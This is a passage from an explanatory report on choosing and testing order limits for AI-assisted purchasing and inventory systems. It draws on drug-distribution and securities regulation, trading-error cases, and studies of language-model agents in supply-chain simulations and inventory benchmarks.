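A replay usually tests the rule on orders that buyers placed, and an AI system may order differently. The company can test the rule on the system's live recommendations by running it silently, for example in AWS's logging mode, so that it records what it would have stopped but blocks nothing. The run has to cover many recommendations, because a rule with a true false-stop rate of 1 percent still has about a 5 percent chance of producing no false stops in 300 correct ones. A single product with weekly orders would take almost six years to produce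 that many, so the company has to pool data across its products here too.

A company can measure the catch rate faster by altering correct orders to create known errors, because real errors are rare. With 1,000 products and an error rate of 0.5 percent, a four-week silent run contains about 20 errors, and the company may not recognise all of them. If the wholesaler multiplies each of its twelve orders by 12, as if cases and units had been confused, the results range from 480 to 840 cases, and a limit of 100 catches them all. If it doubles them instead, as would happen if a case held two units, a limit of 100 catches only 4 of the 12, a limit of 84 catches 10, and a limit of 70 catches all of them.

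The catch rate therefore depends on which errors the company inserts. It should base the mix on mistakes its own systems have made, and treat the result as an estimate for those mistakes only. The 2021 survey on reject options describes a related shortcut, in which developers add harmful examples to the training data and set the share of rejections equal to the share they added. This would be risky for the wholesaler, because the number of errors it inserts is unrelated to the number its AI system makes.

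Someone has to decide whether each stopped recommendation was correct, preferably after the week's sales are known, and also review some of the orders that passed. Missed errors are harder to find. In the example with 10,000 recommendations, only 10 of the 9,761 that passed were wrong, so a random sample of 500 would contain at least one of them about 40 percent of the time. Checking returned goods, emergency orders and unsold stock is a better way to find them.

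If the company tries twenty limits on last year's orders and picks the best, part of that limit's success will be luck. A fairer test is to choose the limit using the first nine months and measure how well it works on the last three.

In July 2024, Amazon Business introduced a machine-learning model that recommends limits for a customer's item prices, item subtotals, order totals, shipping fees and delivery dates. It bases them on the customer's past orders and rejections. An administrator in the customer's company can change any recommended limit and see an estimate of the new rejection rate before saving the change. The feature is available only in the United States.

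Raising the price tolerance from 10 to 30 percent will reduce rejections, but the estimated rejection rate doesn't measure how much more the customer will pay for the orders that now go through. The customer has to work that out separately. Amazon earns money when orders are completed.

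## Why is there no standard limit that every project can copy?

A single rule, such as a limit of twice the average order, can be far too loose for one product and far too strict for another, even if both have the same average. Companies therefore have to do the work of choosing and testing limits themselves.

### One multiplier, two products

Suppose the wholesaler also sells paint, mainly to building contractors who need it for large jobs. Its last twelve weekly paint orders were 20, 0, 150, 30, 10, 0, 250, 40, 0, 20, 50 and 30 cases. The mean is 50 cases, the same as for the first product, but the orders vary far more.

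| | First product | Paint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 8.54 | 75 |
| Limit of twice the mean | 100 | 100 |
| Distance from the mean to the limit | 5.9 standard deviations | 0.67 standard deviations |
| Past orders above the limit | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

For the first product, the limit is so far above normal orders that it will stop almost nothing except gross errors. For paint, it would have blocked the orders for 150 and 250 cases, both of which the contractors needed. If that pattern continued, the wholesaler would have about nine false stops a year on paint alone.

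The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.17 for the first product and 1.5 for paint. A limit of m times the mean is (m − 1) ÷ CV standard deviations above the mean. For a limit three standard deviations above the mean, the wholesaler needs m = 1 + 3 × CV, which is 1.5 for the first product and 5.5 for paint.

A company could copy a limit of three standard deviations above the mean instead of twice the mean, but the false-stop rate could still be anywhere from almost zero to 10 percent, depending on the product. Copying a target false-stop rate, such as 1 percent, avoids this variation, but 1 percent may be the wrong target for a product with different costs.

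Quantity limits don't work very well for paint. If the model confuses cases with units and multiplies an order by 12, the result for the first product is far above any correct order, but a paint order for 20 cases becomes 240, which is less than the correct order for 250. Any limit high enough for the largest paint job will miss this error. The wholesaler would do better to compare large paint orders with the contractors' own orders.

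### Costs, delivery times and staff

Suppose the wholesaler needs 50 cases and receives 600. If they contain strawberries at $20 a case, most of the extra 550 cases will rot, at a cost of up to $11,000. If they contain tinned tomatoes, the wholesaler can sell the surplus over the next eleven weeks and pay about $300 for storage, at 10 cents per case per week. If a false stop costs $50, the cost rule blocks a strawberry order when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.5 percent, but a tomato order only when that chance exceeds 14 percent.

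A shortage can also cost far more than $50. If running out of a machine part halts a packing line for two hours at $2,000 an hour, a false stop costs $4,000. If storing surplus parts costs only $300, the company should stop an order only when it is at least 93 percent likely to be wrong, so the limit used for strawberries would be a bad choice.

Some errors are easier to reverse than others. A mistaken order costs very little if a buyer checks the orders at eleven and the supplier accepts free cancellations until noon. Money spent on advertising over a weekend can't be recovered on Monday. A shop can correct a wrong price within a minute of noticing it, but it may have to honour the sales it has already made.

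The harm done by holding an order for review depends on the delivery schedule. With daily deliveries, a buyer who answers a day late delays the goods by a day. If the goods come on a ship that sails every four weeks, the same late answer could mean missing the ship and leave the wholesaler without 200 cases, which is four weeks' supply. The limit for goods that come by ship may need to be higher, or the software may need to order last month's quantity while the buyer decides.

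The same rule has different effects depending on the length of the order history. If demand is stable, a limit equal to the largest past order stops 1 in 13 correct orders after twelve weeks of records, but only 1 in 521 after ten years. A new branch that copies the rule from an old one would at first stop 40 times as many correct orders.

The right limit also depends on how many staff can review the orders it stops. If a limit stops 2 percent of weekly orders, a company with 1,000 products has 20 to review, which takes a buyer less than two hours at five minutes each. A company with 100,000 products has 2,000, which would keep more than four people busy full time. With only one buyer, the larger company has to raise the limit, check only its most expensive products, or use a response that doesn't need a person, such as clipping.

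### Limits on drug orders

US distributors of controlled drugs have the longest record of comparing orders with past purchases. Federal regulations require them to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders to the DEA. The regulations list unusual size, unusual frequency and substantial departure from a normal pattern as signs of a suspicious order, but give no number for any of them. *Comments by HDA on the DEA Proposed Rule* (2021), from the distributors' trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, described a proposed revision as the first substantive change to this regulation in almost 50 years.

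For example, if a pharmacy normally buys 100 packs of a painkiller once a month, an order for 500 would be unusual in size. Ordering 100 packs every week would be unusual in frequency. If the pharmacy stopped buying ordinary medicines and ordered only the painkiller, it would depart from its normal pattern. A limit on the size of each order would catch only the first of these.

The voluntary formula in the DEA's 2004 manual used a factor of 3 or 8, depending on the type of drug. US law sorts controlled drugs into schedules, with stricter rules for lower-numbered schedules. The DEA applied a factor of 3 to Schedules II and III, and a factor of 8 to Schedules III, IV and V and to uncontrolled products sold over the counter. Because Schedule III is in both groups, distributors had to decide which factor to use for those drugs. The formula includes no reason for choosing 3 or 8.

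The DEA received a report only if a customer exceeded the limit in two consecutive months or in three months out of six. If a normal customer has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit in any month and the months are independent, the chance of doing so in two given consecutive months is 0.25 percent. This rule reduces false alarms and suits a search for customers who repeatedly buy too much, but the wholesaler has to stop the first order of 600 cases without waiting for a second.

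### Three reports in four years

Even experts who examine the same orders can disagree about which are unusual. DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the agency's ruling on a Louisiana distributor, covers sales of the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone from January 2014 to April 2018, when the company reported three suspicious orders. From April 2017, its software flagged orders more than 10 times the average of the previous 90 days. The same multiplier would give the wholesaler a limit of 500 cases for its first product.

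A DEA statistician compared each pharmacy's transactions with one another using the quartile fence, with a multiplier of 3 instead of the usual 1.5. The statistician found 7,252 unusually large sales of oxycodone and 4,948 of hydrocodone. According to testimony in the case, there is no single correct multiplier, and statisticians use values from 1.5 to 6. For the wholesaler's first product, the limit would range from 69.5 to 114.5 cases, depending on the multiplier.

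The company's expert objected to other choices besides the multiplier. The statistician had judged each sale using all four years of data, including purchases made after that sale. The statistician had also ignored package sizes and hydrocodone's move to a stricter schedule in late 2014, and had examined single order lines rather than running totals. The expert thought these choices had made the count too high in some respects and too low in others.

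The statistician then repeated the analysis, judging each sale only against earlier purchases. The totals barely changed, at 6,816 for oxycodone and 5,222 for hydrocodone, but the company pointed out that many of the flagged sales were different. Two methods can therefore flag nearly the same share of orders and still stop different ones, so a similar number of alerts doesn't mean that a new limit works like the old one.

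The DEA decided it did not need an exact count, because the regulation leaves the design of the system to the distributor and either total was far above the three reports the company had made. An unusually large order is not necessarily illegal, so the roughly 12,000 flagged sales don't show how many drugs reached the black market. But the company admitted that its reports were insufficient and that its monitoring had fallen short.

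A better multiplier alone would not have fixed the system. In March 2016, an employee noted that one pharmacy's purchases of an item seemed "quite elevated". The company didn't report the order, recorded no explanation for it and kept supplying the pharmacy. It also told investigators that it kept no record once it had cleared a possible suspicious order, so no one could check later whether staff had been right to release the drugs. The DEA concluded that it could no longer trust the company with its registrations.

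Courts have also examined how companies handled unusual orders. In the Masters case, employees shipped orders that had been held, without reporting them. In San Francisco, a federal judge ruled that the pharmacy chain Walgreens could be held responsible for contributing to the city's opioid crisis. According to KQED's *Pharmacists Were Pressured to Fill, Fill, Fill*, the failures included not identifying and reporting suspicious orders.

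### When a drug limit keeps patients waiting

Under DEA guidance from January 2023, each manufacturer or distributor may decide whether to set thresholds and at what levels, and the agency has no role in setting or revising them. The DEA repeated this position in a December 2025 letter to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. According to that letter, however, a 2022 legal settlement with states and local governments requires the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and Cencora, to have thresholds for the pharmacies they supply.

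The association had asked about buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction that is itself a controlled drug. When more people start treatment, pharmacies need more of it, and a limit based on past purchases may block the increase. In a 2023 letter, the DEA and the US health department asked distributors to examine their thresholds carefully so that patients could get buprenorphine "without undue delay". The letter is evidence that regulators take the problem seriously, but it doesn't estimate how many patients have had to wait.

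The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the distributors' association, raised a broader concern about disrupting supplies to patients. In its 2021 comments, it supported a proposal to give companies two options for a suspicious order. They could cancel and report it immediately, or investigate and ship it if they resolved every cause for suspicion. The association also asked for at least seven business days to investigate, instead of seven calendar days. Its members would benefit from looser rules, but the two options address a real difference between drugs. Cancelling may be the safer choice for a painkiller that people often abuse, but a few days' delay in supplying buprenorphine could interrupt someone's treatment.

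### A trading rule without numbers

US securities regulators require limits but leave their size to each firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which the Dow Jones share index fell about 1,000 points within minutes. The rule, Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to reject apparent duplicates and orders that exceed "appropriate" credit or capital thresholds or "appropriate price or size parameters", but it does not define "appropriate".

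Instead, the rule regulates how firms manage their limits. A broker has to document its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of SEC staff, explains that choosing a dollar amount takes business judgement. The broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure and how it checks that the figure is still suitable. It may change a threshold after an order has exceeded it, but should record why.

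A broker may use an exchange's software for these checks, but it can't leave the choice of financial limits to the exchange. In its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, criticises firms that let a trading venue set their thresholds without their involvement. It also criticises limits that don't fit a firm's business model, and price and size limits that don't account for how easily a security trades. FINRA recommends adjusting controls to the security, the firm's business and market conditions.

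The wholesaler could adopt the same requirements without copying anyone else's number. For each limit, it could record who chose the limit, which orders it was based on, how many correct orders it would have stopped, and when someone will next review it.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

When a rule gives no numbers, a firm can set limits so high that they block almost nothing. In September 2016, Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million over its trading controls. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. It had applied a limit of 5 million shares per order to a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of the stock's total trading. If the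 wholesaler set its limit at 63 working days of normal orders, or about 630 cases, the mistaken order for 600 would pass.

Other limits at Merrill Lynch were as high as 25 million shares. The firm cut these to 50,000 after the investigation began. The old limits were hard blocks that nobody could override, but they had little effect because hardly any order was large enough to reach them.

The best-documented error involved shares of the oil company Anadarko on May 17, 2013. Intercontinental Exchange's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes how a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares less than a minute before the market closed. Worried that part of the order was stuck, the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and told the software to sell them aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled all trades at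 or below $87.56.

Merrill Lynch's limit would have allowed an order for 10 million Anadarko shares, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016). That was about three times the stock's average daily volume, which was around 3.3 million shares, given that the order for 400,000 shares was about 12 percent of it. A limit of 10 percent of daily volume would have stopped that order but not a second one, which was about 4.5 percent of daily volume. The firm also needed to check for duplicate orders and for prices far from the market.

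The new limit of 50,000 shares would not work as a standard either. It is about 1.5 percent of Anadarko's daily volume but 63 percent for the stock that traded 79,000 shares a day. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a legal blog's summary of the SEC's order, describes another error in which a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market at once instead of spreading it over the day. The price rose 4 percent in less than two seconds. A limit of 50,000 shares would have blocked that order, even though the customer did want 200,000.

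Merrill Lynch had reviewed its controls regularly. According to SEC Actions, the firm confirmed that the controls were in place and working as expected, but never considered whether such high thresholds were effective. It had asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous, which gave them reason to doubt that the thresholds were effective. Merrill Lynch settled without admitting or denying the findings. A spokesman told reporters that most of the erroneous trades had been cancelled and that the bank knew of no harm to clients.

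### Is a common starting value better than none?

Despite these differences, one could still argue for a standard starting value, because working out a separate limit for every product takes time and the company has no protection until that is done. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader clicked past a warning, and there was no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

Suppose the wholesaler starts by setting every product's limit at three times its mean order, which is 150 cases for both the first product and paint. For the first product, this limit would have allowed all twelve correct orders and would catch any of them if the model multiplied it by 12, so it is clearly better than no limit.

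For paint, the same limit would have stopped one correct order in twelve, the one for 250 cases. It would catch the multiplication error in eight of the nine weeks with an order, missing only the week in which 10 cases became 120. If 5 in 1,000 recommendations contain this error, the limit catches four or five of them and causes about 83 false stops. At $50 per false stop, it saves money only if an error costs more than about $930. Paint keeps well, so if a surplus costs only $300 to store, the wholesaler would be better off with no limit on paint until it has a more suitable one. Twelve orders are too few to estimate the false-stop rate precisely, but the calculation shows that a shared limit can lose more money than it saves when orders vary a lot and errors cost little.

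A company can reduce that harm by using the common value only for warnings at first, or by sorting its products into a few groups with different multipliers. The wholesaler might use a multiplier of 2 for products with a CV below 0.3, 6 for those with a CV above 1, and a value in between for the rest. These multipliers would still be rough, but a limit of 6 × 50 = 300 cases would allow all twelve paint orders.

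The more lasting risk is that nobody replaces the starting value. A limit that rarely stops anything causes no complaints, and it will pass every annual check that covers only whether the software works. The company could give each starting value an expiry date, perhaps after three months, and require a named person to replace it or justify keeping it. If the date passes without a decision, the software should alert that person's manager and keep the old limit, because removing it would leave the product with no check.

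## Do limits make AI ordering decisions better when tested?

A simple spending limit made language models' orders cheaper and more consistent when Long and colleagues tested it in simulations where the models ran a small supply chain. There is less direct evidence on caps for individual orders, although inventory theory shows that a cap can improve an ordering rule even when nobody makes a mistake.

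### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes another two. Storing a case costs 0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what the final customers buy. In the standard game, they want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 after that.

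Players often turn this small change into enormous orders. The retailer runs short and orders extra, the wholesaler treats the extra as a rise in demand and orders even more, and so on up to the factory. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. Many players make it worse by forgetting the beer already on its way to them.

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with agents that used the same language model and ran each setup 30 times with identical customer demand. Orders differed little between runs for the retailer but a lot for the factory, and the differences grew over the 25 weeks of the game. Orders varied even when customers wanted exactly 4 cases every week, so that variation must have come from the agents.

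The researchers then gave each agent a fixed budget equal to twice the total customer demand and rejected any order the agent couldn't pay for. Customers want 184 cases in 25 weeks, so if a case costs one unit of money, each agent could buy 368. The budget limits total spending, so an agent could still spend it all in one week. The prompt also has a place for information about the budget, so some of the effect may come from agents ordering less because they knew about the limit.

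### How much the limit saved

The limit reduced average costs for all four models in this table, which comes from a 20-week version of the game.

| Model | Average cost without limit | Average cost with limit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | 41% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 708 | 3% |

Switching to a better model saved more than adding the limit. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70 percent, and GPT-4o mini with the limit cost twice as much as GPT-5 mini without it. Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases. A spending limit can't fix these orders, so the software also has to check that each order is valid.

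Telling the agents what customers had bought each week also saved money, but these savings overlapped with those from the limit. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 1,765 with this information, 1,608 with the limit and 1,596 with both.

For comparison, eleven teams of students had an average cost of 3,207. A few very poor results raised that average, and the median team's cost was 1,735. Without the limit, GPT-5 mini did worse than the median team, but with the limit it did slightly better. The researchers excluded a twelfth team from the average because its cost was 208,920, a result that a spending limit would probably have prevented.

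Long and colleagues report two different average savings for Qwen-3 4B, 3 percent and 22 percent. They don't explain the difference directly, but their appendix suggests that it comes from the length of the game. The 3 percent is from the 20-week game and the 22 percent is from the 25-week game, which they used to study reliability. Mistakes build up over time, so the extra weeks matter a lot. Without the limit, the average cost is 728 after 20 weeks and 1,585 after 25. However, the appendix labels the 20-week results "Qwen2.5 3B Instruct", an older and smaller model, so either the label is wrong or the two savings belong to different models.

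In the 25-week game, the limit improved reliability even more than it improved the average. The coefficient of variation between runs fell from 26 to 12 percent, and the cost of the worst run fell by 45 percent. Llama's results also varied less in the shorter game, but the coefficient fell only from 46 to 37 percent.

### Voting and training

The researchers also tried to make the agents more consistent by asking the same question 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. Orders still varied widely between runs, and using the median answer gave similar results. Long and colleagues conclude that the models had no stable ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog. Using the most common answer doesn't correct systematic errors. If a model overlooks 20 cases due to arrive next week, most of its 100 answers, including the most common one, will be about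 20 cases too high.

Voting can also leave a lot of variation in orders when two answers are almost equally common. Suppose a model answers "8 cases" 52 percent of the time and "20 cases" 48 percent of the time. If each order is decided by a majority vote over 100 answers, 20 cases still wins about 31 percent of the time, so one run may order 8 cases and another 20.

Any variation that remains then grows along the chain. In the researchers' simplified model, each company orders enough to bring its stock up to θ times its demand forecast, and λ is the weight of the latest order in that forecast. At each step up the chain, the variance caused by an earlier company's inconsistent decisions grows by a factor of at least

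Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With θ = 3, a common choice when deliveries take two weeks, and λ = 0.2, the factor is 2.6. The factory is three steps above the retailer, so the variance caused by the retailer's inconsistency is at least 2.6³, or about 18, times as large in the factory's orders, and the standard deviation is about four times as large.

Training worked better than voting. The researchers trained Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning on simulated games with random demand, strengthening the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. The table shows results for the standard 25-week game. The figures for the limit were calculated from the reported percentages.

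| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between runs | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or training | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Adding the limit to the trained model brought only small further gains. After training, no agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week, so there were fewer extreme orders left to stop.

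But this training needs information that most companies lack. The trained model learned from the results of all four companies in the chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training. A real wholesaler rarely knows its suppliers' and customers' costs. It also can't retrain a model whose developer keeps the weights private, though it can add a spending limit to any model.

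### A budget set with hindsight

The researchers could set the budget at twice total demand because they had chosen the demand themselves. A real company doesn't know what its total demand will be over the next 25 weeks.

Suppose the company had estimated total demand from the first four weeks of the game. At 4 cases a week, it would have expected to sell 100 cases and set a budget of 200. Actual demand was 184, which would have left only 16 cases for building up stock. If demand had risen to 12 cases a week instead of 8, an agent that ordered exactly what customers wanted would have used up its budget in week 20. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the limit is difficult when demand is uncertain, and they report results for only one budget size.

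The end of the game also favours a limit on total spending. An order takes three weeks to arrive, so an agent that has no money left in the last three weeks loses nothing. A real company that did the same would have empty shelves in week 26. A weekly or monthly limit could reduce this problem, but the study doesn't show whether it would save as much.

### A formula with an order cap

InventoryBench, the benchmark in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, covers many more situations than the Beer Game but has only one company in each. Of its 1,320 cases, 720 use artificial demand and 600 use sales of 200 products from the fashion chain H&M. Each case lasts about a year. If a product is out of stock, customers don't come back for it, so the sale is lost. Deliveries arrive immediately, after four weeks, or after an unpredictable delay, and some orders never arrive.

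Written out in full, the benchmark's conventional ordering formula is:

- target = (1 + L) × mean + z × √(1 + L) × s
- cap = mean + 1.645 × s
- order = target − (stock on hand + orders on the way), but at least zero and at most the cap

Here L is the delivery time in weeks, and the mean and standard deviation s come from all weekly demand so far. The value of z is higher when a lost sale is expensive compared with storage. It is zero when the profit on an item equals the cost of storing it for a week, and 1.645 when the profit is 19 times that cost. If demand follows a normal distribution, it exceeds the cap in about 5 percent of weeks.

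Suppose the wholesaler starts with empty shelves and waits four weeks for each delivery. It expects weekly demand to have the same mean (50 cases) and standard deviation (8.54 cases) as its twelve past orders. With z = 1.645, the target is 281 cases and the cap is 64. Without the cap, the wholesaler orders 281 cases in the first week, and they all arrive in week five. With the cap, it orders 64 cases in each of the first four weeks and 25 in the fifth.

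If customers want exactly 50 cases every week, both versions sell the same amount, but the cap reduces the stock the wholesaler has to store in weeks five to eight. Without the cap, the wholesaler has 231, 181, 131 and 81 cases left over at the end of those weeks, compared with 14, 28, 42 and 56 with it. From week nine on, there is no difference.

In a third of the cases, deliveries arrive immediately, so L is zero and the target is mean + z × s. Since z is never above 1.645 in the benchmark, the target never exceeds the cap in these cases, and the cap has no effect on the formula's orders.

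### Letting the model override the formula

The study compared four ways to decide on orders. A score of 1 means the company earned as much as if it had served every customer immediately and never had stock left over. In *SabreAgent*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recalculated the scores for each type of delivery from the published results. The table shows their figures for the language model Gemini 3 Flash, with artificial and real demand combined.

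| Who decides | Immediate delivery | Four weeks | Unpredictable, some orders lost | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.445 |
| Model alone | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.494 |
| Formula suggests, model may override | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.538 |
| Model estimates demand, formula decides | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.501 |

The model that could override the formula had the best overall score, but overriding was better only when orders could disappear. When deliveries were predictable, the best arrangement was for the model to estimate demand and the formula, including its cap, to make the final decision. The results by delivery time therefore don't support the conclusion that a binding cap does more harm than good.

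The formula did badly in those cases because it counted lost orders as still on the way. For one H&M top, it treated 936 items as incoming and recommended ordering none. The model inferred that several shipments had been lost and only 390 items were available, so it ordered 210. Raising or removing the cap would not have corrected the formula's recommendation, which was too low.

InventoryBench can't isolate the effect of the cap because it doesn't test the formula without a cap or a model that chooses freely below one. When the model overrides the formula, it can change the stock target and exceed the cap at the same time, so the score reflects both.

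The scoring also hides some of the benefit a limit could have. Any result below zero counts as zero, so an order that wipes out a year's profit scores the same as one that costs ten times as much. Preventing the larger loss is a main reason to have a limit.

There is indirect evidence that a cap could help the model when it decides alone, because it orders too much regardless of the costs. The model ended about 75 percent of weeks with stock left over, whether a lost sale cost as much as a week's storage or 19 times as much. In the cases with steady demand, four-week deliveries and equal costs, the formula scored 0.519 and the model scored 0.015.

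The fourth arrangement bases the cap on the model's own demand estimate, so it has the same weakness as a price check that relies on the agent's own expected price. If the model estimates weekly demand at 600 cases instead of 50, the cap also rises to at least 600. The wholesaler could instead set the target from the model's estimate and the cap from the wholesaler's own sales records.

Grok 4.1 Fast also did best when it could override the formula, scoring 0.514, but GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 in all three arrangements that used it. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* provides stronger evidence for leaving the calculation to conventional software. Costs were 32.1 percent lower when a language model only gathered the inputs than when GPT-4o chose the orders, and giving GPT-4o perfect inputs did not improve its decisions.

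All these models are older or smaller than today's best. Stronger models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that limits prevented here, so a limit might save less. These tests don't show how often a stronger model would still make an extreme error.

InventoryBench's formula is also fairly weak for its kind. Liu and colleagues, who work for the Chinese retailer JD.com, scored 0.618 with conventional software designed for the benchmark's costs and delivery rules. Adding two components that a language model helped design in advance raised the score to 0.631, though no language model took part in the weekly decisions.

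In 124 of the cases, a model could also adjust this system's orders within fixed bounds. For real products, the adjustments raised the score by 0.010 when orders could be lost but lowered it by 0.030 when deliveries took four weeks. The other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A company may therefore want to let a model adjust orders only in situations the formula handles badly.

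### Why a cap can improve the ordering rule itself

The formula in InventoryBench is a capped base-stock policy. Without the cap, it would be a plain base-stock policy, which always orders enough to reach its target. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023), the plain policy is the best possible if customers wait for missing goods and costs are proportional to quantities. If customers buy elsewhere instead, it is not the best when deliveries take at least one period, and it performs worse as delivery times increase.

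A base-stock policy adjusts fully to every change in sales, so a large order placed after a busy week may arrive a month later in a quiet one. The opposite approach is to order the same amount every week, regardless of sales. This approaches the best possible result as delivery times become very long, because today's stock then helps little in predicting what the company will need when the order arrives.

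*Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) describes the capped policy as a combination of a base-stock policy and a constant weekly order. If the cap is very high, it never takes effect, and the policy is an ordinary base-stock policy. If the target is very high, the company orders the full cap every week. Between these extremes, the company responds to sales but spreads large orders over several weeks.

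Johansen and Thorstenson introduced the policy in 2008, according to *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021), and Linwei Xin analysed its performance in a 2021 paper. With a well-chosen target and cap, its average cost was 0.71 percent above the lowest possible cost on 32 standard test problems. *A 1.932 Guarantee for (r,Q) Policies in Continuous-Review Lost-Sales Inventory Systems* (2026) reports that Xin has since proved that the best policy of this kind never costs more than 7/3 (about 2.33) times the optimum. The proof assumes that weekly demands are independent and follow the same distribution, and that placing an order has no fixed cost. For companies that can order at any moment, the 2026 paper lowers the bound to √2 (about 1.41). These bounds cover the worst case, so the 0.71 percent is a better guide to typical problems.

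The cap in a capped base-stock policy has a different purpose from a safety limit. It may regularly reduce correct orders, whereas a safety limit should rarely stop one. The wholesaler's cap of 64 cases is below its largest past order of 70.

Reducing an order does less harm here because the formula carries the shortfall forward. If the wholesaler needs 80 cases to reach its target and the cap allows 64, its stock remains 16 cases below the target, and the formula adds those 16 to the next order. A language model whose order has been cut from 80 to 64 will make up the difference only if it takes the cut into account. Applying a cap from this theory to a model's orders could therefore cause repeated shortages.

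Liu and colleagues found that a cap also helps when suppliers lose orders. If two of the wholesaler's orders disappear, an uncapped policy replaces both at once, and the replacement arrives as one large delivery that takes weeks to sell. A cap spreads the replacement over several orders. In their system, the cap is a multiple of recent demand, and the software searches for the best multiple in each case.

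An automated search with a language model had proposed this version of the rule. Of the 52 changes it tried, only one became part of the final system. In cases with lost orders, the change raised the score by 0.023 on average. Nearly all of the gain came from cases with real products, which improved by 0.046, compared with 0.003 for cases with artificial demand. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the benefit of an order cap, but the change also included a new way of estimating recent demand.

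### An ordering rule written by AI

A language model can also write an ordering rule once, and ordinary software then applies it every week. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave several models a mathematical description of an inventory problem and asked for a program that would solve any problem of that type. OR stands for operations research, the study of such planning problems. The strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, wrote a rule whose costs were 2.5 to 4.1 percent lower than those of the best conventional policies, including capped base-stock, when deliveries took five to ten periods.

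This rule has no specially tuned cap. It has only the physical order limit that was part of the problem, which is 15 items when average demand is 5. Instead of simply adding up everything on the way, the rule estimates how much stock will be left when the new order arrives:

order = target − expected remaining stock − γ × standard deviation of remaining stock

The order can't be negative or exceed the physical limit. The program chooses the target and γ by simulation. In Baek's tests, the best γ was always negative, so the rule ordered more when the remaining stock was harder to predict.

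This can work better because it accounts for when deliveries arrive. Suppose the wholesaler has empty shelves, 200 cases on the way and weekly demand of 50, and a new order will arrive in four weeks. If 50 cases arrive each week until then, nothing will be left when the new order comes. If all 200 arrive in the last week, 150 will be left, because the earlier customers will have gone elsewhere. A base-stock policy orders the same amount in both situations, with or without a cap. The AI-written rule orders 150 fewer cases in the second situation, or none if it would otherwise have ordered fewer than 150.

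Researchers had already developed policies that project future stock in this way. Adding the term for uncertainty reduced costs by a further 0.447 percent on average, so most of the rule's design was not new. For the wholesaler, the result means a better estimate of future stock can make a finely tuned cap unnecessary. The wholesaler would still need a safety limit, because the rule received exact figures for demand, stock and deliveries. If a faulty database reported no deliveries on the way, the rule would order too much, and only the physical limit would cap the order.

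Baek's comparison also shows that results from older models can quickly go out of date. On six problems small enough to solve exactly, the program written by gpt-5.1, released in November 2025, had costs between 30 and 79 percent above the optimum. The program written by gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, had costs at most 0.14 percent above it.

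## Do people heed the warnings?

A limit that produces a warning or holds an order for review works only if someone reads the message and judges the order. The best records of how people respond come from hospitals, where staff override about nine in ten high-dose warnings. They mostly have good reasons, but they also override many of the warnings that matter.

### 711 warnings in one window

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The *Final Notices* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority describe how the planned sale became an order for $444 billion. The two regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

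1. At 8:54, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders to sell 349 different shares for a total of $444 billion.
2. The trader checked one field that normally shows the basket's value. A data feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.
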